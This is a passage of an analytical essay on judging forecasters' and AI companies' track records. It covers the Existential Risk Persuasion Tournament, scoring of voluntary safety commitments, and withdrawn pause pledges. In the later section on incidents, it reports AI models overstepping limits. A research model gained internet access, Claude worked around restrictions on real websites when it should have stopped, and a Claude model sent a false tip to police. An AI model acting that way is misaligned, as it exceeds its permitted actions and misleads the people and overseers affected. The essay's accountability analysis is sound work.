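Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but thought that Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. He argued that pioneers will always have mixed records, and that many people have clean records only because they never made a big claim. In his view, when a thinker spots an important danger decades early, the general direction of their thinking is worth following, even if one discounts their exact probabilities. Gwern added that most of the researchers whose milder views Garfinkel preferred would not have been working on the problem without Yudkowsky.

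Another commenter defended even the failed dates. In 1999 Yudkowsky's best estimate for AI surpassing humans was 2020. That was too early, but nearly everyone else at the time regarded the idea as absurd or centuries away, and the commenter thought 2020 would turn out to be much closer to the truth. This is a fair point, because a forecaster's errors mean little until one compares them with other people's errors on the same question.

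Garfinkel replied that when people move towards an early warner's estimate, it doesn't follow that the estimate was ever sensible. As an analogy, suppose that in 2020 somebody had put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50%. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then led most people to raise their own estimates, though not to anywhere near 50%. Pioneers may also grow attached to their theories, and they are sometimes early because they are too easily convinced.

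How much this matters depends on what the listener is deciding. Ngo thought that halving Yudkowsky's probabilities would rarely change a decision about which research to fund. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disagreed, using the example of work to prevent a pandemic that would kill everyone. Such work achieves little if AI then kills everyone, so someone who puts the chance of AI doing so at 50% should halve the work's value, and someone who puts it at 99.99% should divide the value by 10,000. Shah had heard secondhand that Yudkowsky's figure was around 99.99%. Others in the discussion guessed it was nearer 95%, which would mean dividing by 20.

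Ngo answered that, instead of averaging probabilities, one should give each serious worldview a share of the money to be spent on its priorities. Shah pointed out that somebody still has to set the shares, and that moving one from 30% to 50% redirects a fifth of the budget. So a record of original ideas is a good reason to read someone's arguments carefully, but deciding whether the risk is 5% or 95% requires evidence of accuracy, which such a record does not provide.

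### From one subject to another

Some of the commenters judged Yudkowsky by his essays on quantum physics. One, a former professional physicist, found that he reached the right conclusions on matters that confuse many specialists, and trusted him more as a result. Another thought he had been far too sure of the "many-worlds" interpretation, and saw the same fault in his views on AI. Christiano replied that this was not really a track record, since no experiment had settled the question. The physicist was checking Yudkowsky's opinions against his own, which is reasonable for an expert but doesn't help the novice in Goldman's problem.

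People who are right about one subject may be more likely to be right about another. *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) half-jokingly suggests a way to pick an economist without learning any economics. One would find an idea that once seemed bizarre and now looks true, such as the claim that people reached the Americas before the Clovis culture of about 13,000 years ago, and then take investment advice from the economists who believed it when it was unpopular.

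But some people like any unpopular idea. Suppose that among 1,000 economists, 100 are excellent judges who accept 40% of true fringe ideas and 2% of false ones. Another 100 are contrarians who accept 80% of fringe ideas whether true or false, and the remaining 800 accept 2% of either kind. The early believers in a true fringe idea would then include 40 excellent judges, 80 contrarians and 16 others. About 29% of them would be excellent judges, compared with 10% of all the economists, but most would be contrarians. Among the early believers who had also rejected a fringe idea that turned out to be false, about 55% would be excellent judges.

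Even an excellent forecaster may be less accurate on an unfamiliar subject, because part of anyone's accuracy comes from knowing the subject. The Good Judgment Project's questions covered many countries and topics, so its results are decent evidence of a general skill at short-term political forecasting, but weaker evidence of skill at forecasting technology.

### From three years to a century

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, tried to connect short-run and long-run forecasts. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, many of them specialists in particular dangers. They estimated the chance of catastrophes by 2100 and answered questions about the next few years. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at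 3%.

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the short-run questions had answers, and the institute published a follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
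|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each of these, the experts assigned the true outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this greatly overstates the evidence because all four results reflect the same fact, that language models improved faster than expected.

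The two groups were about equally accurate over the full set of questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. The follow-up also found no clear relationship between people's short-run accuracy and how worried they were about the long run. With only 38 questions and fewer than 200 people, it could have missed a weak relationship, but nobody can fairly cite these results to show that the better forecasters agree with them.

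The formula for regression to the mean can predict someone's long-run accuracy from their short-run record, but *r* then has to be the correlation between short-run and long-run accuracy, not the 0.65 correlation between accuracy in one year and the next. Nobody has measured the short-run to long-run correlation for forecasts of the year 2100. If it were 0.1, a forecaster with a lead of 0.20 on short-run questions would have an expected lead of only 0.02 on long-run ones.

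Tetlock's earlier research found that political experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists had beaten non-specialists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in borders. So expertise can improve forecasts decades ahead on some questions, but a good record on one long-run question does not guarantee the same on another.

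Waiting will not settle a disagreement about extinction either. Suppose one person puts the risk at 10% over a century and another at 1%, and both spread it evenly over time. The first gives humanity about a 99% chance of surviving the next decade, and the second gives it 99.9%. A decade of survival therefore shifts the odds on which of them is right by only about 1%.

They could learn more by agreeing in advance on earlier signs. Suppose the first forecaster sees a 40% chance that an AI system will copy itself to outside computers without permission by 2030 if AI will eventually cause extinction, and a 10% chance if it will not. An estimate of 10% for extinction should then rise to about 31% if the copying happens and fall to about 7% if it does not. The forecaster might still be wrong about how the sign relates to the catastrophe, but other people could at least see whether the forecaster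 changed the estimate as promised.

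## AI developers and their promises

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems have made promises such as to stop training a model if they cannot make it safe. They could lose far more by keeping these promises than a forecaster does by keeping a promise to revise an estimate. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the companies' promises can check whether they kept earlier ones. Some critics collect examples of broken promises, while other researchers score every company on the same criteria.

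### Collecting breaches

*Artificial Guarantees*, a web page by the campaign group ControlAI, pairs "What They Say" with "What They Do" for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In one entry, Anthropic says it will not work to advance the state of the art, then announces that a new model "raises the industry bar for intelligence". In another, it supports government testing and auditing in general but lobbies against the testing and auditing in a California bill. OpenAI says being a non-profit keeps it accountable to humanity, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, later tells shareholders that it may become a for-profit company.

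The page has eight distinct pairs, four for each company. Only the one about advancing the state of the art clearly concerns something a company said it would not do, and people dispute whether Anthropic meant it as a commitment. Most of the others contrast a company's stated views with its lobbying, or record a change of tone. A change of tone may be worrying, but it doesn't break a promise. For example, Altman once said that AI going wrong could mean "lights out for all of us", and later said that AI would change the world less than people think.

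ControlAI gives no dates and does not explain how it chose the entries, so a selection effect is likely. If a developer makes 200 promises and keeps 95% of them, it will break about ten, and a critic looking for four breaches will find them about 99% of the time. A list of four is therefore almost no evidence that a developer is unreliable, unless the breaches are unusually serious. The list can still show where to look, since three of the four entries on Anthropic are about lobbying, where a company's interests are most likely to conflict with its public statements.

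### Scoring every company

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made the same eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft. For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company, and the whole team settled disagreements.

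OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), Anthropic 24 and Google 23. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with four. OpenAI's one-indicator lead over Anthropic means little, because the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores.

Fixed criteria stop a researcher from picking only the failures, but they do not make every point equally meaningful. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would want to advertise anyway. Fourteen got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they made no models that generate them. Meta worked with child-protection groups and so earned the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

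A more basic weakness is that a zero means only that the researchers found no published evidence. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their weights, but companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security. Suppose 60% of companies have a programme for catching employees who might steal the weights, and a tenth of those mention it publicly. A company that doesn't mention such a programme still has a 57% chance of having one.

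A company's silence about a measure is stronger evidence that the measure doesn't exist when secrecy would defeat its purpose. For example, a company that pays outsiders to report flaws has to tell them about the scheme. If 60% of companies had such a scheme and 95% of those advertised it, a company's silence would lower the chance that it had one from 60% to 7%. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment, which is probably a worse sign than the eleven zeros on weight security.

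The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers safety practices more broadly. It has 37 indicators in six domains. The previous edition included 35 of the indicators, so the institute could not have chosen those to fit this year's scandals. Seven outside experts each graded the domains they knew about, and the institute averaged their grades. The table includes two of the six domains. "Existential safety" concerns plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

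| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Existential safety | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | B− | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | D | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D | No |
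| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D− | No |

The letter grades exaggerate some differences and hide others. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and Anthropic missed a B− by 0.04. All six domains count equally, so a company can make up for weak plans by publishing a lot. Anthropic and OpenAI have the same grade in the domain most relevant to someone who worries mainly about losing control of AI.

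The five companies that answered the institute's survey are also the top five in its index. Companies with better practices may have more to report, but answering the survey is also one of the indicators, and the answers give reviewers more to reward. The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and cannot verify what companies say. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers of open models, because the businesses that use those models add their own safety controls (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

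### Cheap and expensive promises

Neither scoring system gives much weight to what a developer gave up to keep a promise. The table uses invented percentages to compare a reliable developer with an opportunist, which keeps promises mainly when doing so benefits it.

| Promise | Reliable developer keeps it | Opportunist keeps it | Likelihood ratio if kept | Likelihood ratio if broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
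| Publish a safety report | 98% | 80% | 1.2 | 0.10 |
| Stop training while rivals continue | 70% | 10% | 7 | 0.33 |

A developer gives stronger evidence of reliability by keeping a promise to stop training than by keeping a promise to issue a report. Breaking the promise to report is the worse sign, though, because a reliable developer would seldom have a good reason to skip a report. It might have an honest reason to go on training, such as a fear that a reckless rival would take the lead.

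*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes how Google apparently broke a promise about safety reporting. At the White House in 2023, Google had agreed to publish a report with every major new model, covering safety tests, limitations and effects on society. It made similar promises to the G7 countries that year and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In late March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without a report. Google said on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later it had still not published one. It also did not answer when asked whether it had given the model to British or American government evaluators.

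Kevin Bankston, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, replied that companies unable to keep even their most basic commitments were releasing models too quickly. Google said it had finished the testing, so keeping its promise would have required some writing and perhaps a short delay to the launch. The lapse is therefore hard to excuse, but it is stronger evidence about whether Google publishes its test results than about whether it tests its models.

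Google's good score in the White House study, which counted evidence until three months before the launch, did not predict this. Google was not alone. OpenAI published its report on its Deep Research product weeks after releasing it, and critics complained that Meta's report on Llama 4 was short and vague.

### The promise to stop alone

Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains that Anthropic promised in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy not to train or release models above certain levels of risk until it had the required safeguards. Keeping this promise could have been expensive, because Anthropic might have had to pause while its competitors carried on. The policy also committed the company to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

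In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of the policy, which dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute described the replacement as "consideration" of a pause, depending on what competitors do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The reviewer thought the change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute wants Anthropic to reverse it.

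Withdrawing a promise openly is better than ignoring it, because people then know to stop relying on it. But this does little to help those who had already joined or invested in the company because of the promise. And if a developer can withdraw a promise as soon as it becomes hard to keep, people can't rely on it in the situations it was meant for.

Anthropic kept the commitment for more than two years, but this is also weak evidence, since nothing publicly known in that time required it to pause. According to Amodei, the company first had Mythos-class models in February 2026, the same month it changed the policy, and withheld them from general release because of their hacking ability. Nothing public shows that the old policy would have required it to pause training them, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

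OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause alone. These four companies have different founders and legal structures but face the same competition, which gives some reason to expect other developers to behave the same way. Their record is therefore fairly good evidence that any leading developer's promise to stop alone is not enough reason to count on it doing so.

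### Two pauses in 2026

By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. The Future of Life Institute points out that their conditions were demanding. Several well-funded companies, in countries including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. Each company later paused some work alone, which went beyond what it was still promising to do.

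OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It now trains its leading models without live internet access. During the pause, a spokesperson said people want to know that AI is being developed safely, and that this starts with what companies do themselves.

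Experts and former government evaluators quoted in the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) thought both companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight, shortly before elections and stock market listings. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk diverts attention from present dangers such as military AI.

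On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile blog post, quotes his stated reason, to improve the model's security and alignment. In the essay he was announcing, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he added that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue.

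The essay also called for new laws, and critics focused on them. According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would burden its smaller rivals. He said the company wanted to regulate any model trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, about a hundredth of what the leading models use. The article adds that Google had just released a strong competitor, Gemini 4.

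Outsiders know roughly how long the two pauses were, but not how much they set Anthropic back. If its data or computers would not have been ready before January anyway, the delay made no difference to it. A company could also lose six weeks of its lead without making everyone else much safer. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

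OpenAI's pause followed a specific failure, and even a purely selfish company might stop work to avoid a worse one. Anthropic said no such failure prompted its delay, which makes the delay somewhat better evidence of good will if it really hurt the company's business. But Amodei announced it 11 days after the company's shares began trading, when the news might still lower the share price but could no longer deter buyers in the original sale.

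### The November statement

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before that trading began. Its signers say that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first" and uses safety branding to court investors, employees and the public. They also accuse it of quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company".

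The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported at least 80 signers on the first day, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and several winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Some want to halt AI development, while others want it to go as fast as possible.

Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out the organisers' three charges:

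- Anthropic warns the public about AI that improves itself, but presents it to investors as a competitive advantage. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company's filing for the share sale describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next.
- It dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. According to Mint, the organisers mean bills in California and New York.

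The signers were mostly judging facts that were already public, so a thousand signatures would not make those facts more certain. Their agreement is some evidence that their judgment is right, because people with such different views are unlikely to share one bias. But they may have signed for different reasons. Someone who wants faster AI may object to Anthropic's support for regulation, while someone who wants a pause may object to its pursuit of self-improving AI. A Fields Medal also does not qualify someone to assess a company's safety practices, and nobody knows how many people read the statement and declined to sign it.

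The critics' sources also overlap. The signers include ControlAI's founder, the chair and president of the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers for the institute's index. Hostility to Anthropic is unlikely to explain the index's ranking, though, since Anthropic came first. Ranking a company above eight others is consistent with calling it unsafe, especially when the top grade is a C+.

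### What Anthropic and its defenders say

Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked for comment. A month earlier, Amodei had answered a similar list of complaints from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin's nine complaints included $500 billion of deals for computing power, the dropped pause commitment and a draft federal bill that would override parts of state law.

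Amodei conceded that some of these were mistakes and called others ordinary business. He argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry far more effectively if its own models are among the most advanced. He also offered his own list of things the company had done for safety at a commercial cost:

- It blocks so many questions about biology, in order to stop people making weapons, that scientists joke about it and competitors advertise their looser rules.
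- It had its Mythos-class models in February but did not release one generally until June, and so gave up much of a lead of several months.
- It does not sell to companies under Chinese control, even when they operate through other countries.

The Future of Life Institute reports that in February 2026 Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

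These examples are the right kind of evidence, because an opportunist would probably have taken the money in at least some of them. But Amodei chose them, and Mowshowitz thinks that other considerations left the company little choice in several. The examples also show a willingness to lose sales and part of a lead, but none tests whether the company would risk losing the lead for good, which could happen if it stopped alone.

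Amodei's argument about staying at the front makes much of the company's other conduct hard to interpret, because a developer that sincerely believed it and one that simply wanted to win would both buy enormous amounts of computing power and release the strongest models they safely could. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), a technology journalist judges that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira agreed that Anthropic's employees were sincere, but thought this made the company hypocritical, because its example makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build such systems.

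Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the charge of self-serving regulation more specifically. He said that Congress should override state AI safety laws only with a very strong national standard, and that Anthropic would revise its draft bill to clarify the states' role. Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft had not contained a very strong standard.

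### What gets into the record

Both the lists and the scores can include only what somebody noticed and made public. On 9 October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

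In July, a small Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune, in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), and The Business Times, in *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (October 2026), covered the reaction of the police, who had marked the tip as spam and called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable". Anyone who checked Anthropic's record in August would have found no trace of the incident.

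The number of incidents on a company's public record is the true number times the share the company detects times the share of those it discloses.

| | Incidents | Detected | Disclosed, of those detected | On the public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 100 | 60% | 50% | 30 |
| Careless developer | 200 | 20% | 25% | 10 |

In this invented example, the careless developer has twice as many incidents but a third as many on its record. If the public only counts reported incidents, it rewards developers for not looking for them. A company that reports its own failures may therefore deserve more trust than one that reports none, although the failures still count against it.

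After disclosing an incident, a company can also influence how people understand it. Calvin's list includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that some hacking by Claude was "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not a sign of misaligned goals. The company later walked the letter back.

Other drivers or the police usually see a driverless car crash, but there may be no outside witness when a model misbehaves in a company's own tests. Employees sometimes reveal what outsiders can't see, including a company's priorities, but those who speak up are not a random sample of the staff. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and said that both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers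 of AI development*. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026 both companies began to let outsiders see more. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to what Anthropic's employees have. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

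A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, each within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This is a clear improvement on July, when the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found almost no truly independent review of companies' safety tests. Some developers paid their outside testers. OpenAI had also disclosed that its staff had been using a model widely for some time before outside testing finished.

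The new access also has limits. Both AI companies granted it voluntarily and could presumably end it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Six people cannot watch everything in a large company. METR also works inside both companies, so anything it tends to overlook may go unnoticed in both. Readers of a redacted report have to trust that the missing parts would not have changed its conclusion, though METR could presumably say so publicly if it thought Anthropic was abusing the right to redact.

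Hot Air goes further, arguing that AI safety organisations are too close to Anthropic, financially and personally, to check it. Those ties do not prove a scheme, though the post treats them as proof. But it is reasonable to ask who pays an assessor, and the institute asked companies in its latest survey about their financial and other ties to each outside evaluator.

### Three rules tested

Trusting the developer with the best record is sensible for a customer who has to choose one of the nine companies and wants the one most likely to explain how it tests its models. OpenAI had the highest score in the White House study, and Anthropic has the highest in the 2026 index, so which company has the best record depends on the criteria and the date. A government cannot use this rule to decide whether any of the companies is safe enough, because the best of nine may still be inadequate. Nearly all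 the promises in these records were also easy to keep, so the records are weak evidence about what a company would do if safety required it to give up its lead.

A second rule would be to trust developers founded for safety. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety, and OpenAI itself began as a non-profit that was supposed to benefit humanity. The two companies hold the top two places in the index, which would have a 1 in 36 chance of happening if the order were random. The comparison is rough, because both are also rich American companies that publish a lot, and Google DeepMind is not far behind them. The sample is also only two companies, and one grew out of the other, so they are not independent.

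A founding purpose may therefore predict better everyday practice, but it did not predict which companies would keep an expensive promise to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic weakened their commitments to pause, as did Google and Meta. The current limits on a company's leaders matter more than why its founders started it. According to Exame, an independent trust can elect a majority of Anthropic's board even now that the company is public. That power would be much stronger evidence if the trust had ever publicly overruled management at great expense to the company.

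The third rule, to trust only what outsiders can verify, works best on this evidence. Outsiders could see that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no safety report, and they can compare two versions of Anthropic's policy. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies make future commitments precise enough for the public to check and regularly publish what they have done to meet them.

But the rule is too strict if taken literally. Following it would mean ignoring Anthropic's account of its own incidents in October, which is believable mainly because it was embarrassing. It would also mean ignoring weight security, which a company cannot fully reveal without weakening it. In response, developers might focus on what outsiders can check and neglect the rest. Most people cannot verify anything inside these companies, so in practice they would have to trust METR or another assessor, whose own record is still short.

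A workable way to judge an AI developer's statements would give full weight to what an independent assessor has confirmed, some weight to admissions that hurt the company, and very little to reassurances. Anthropic's delay of training until January could be an early test. An assessor with access to the company's plans could report when training was originally due to start, whether everything was ready by then, and when it began.
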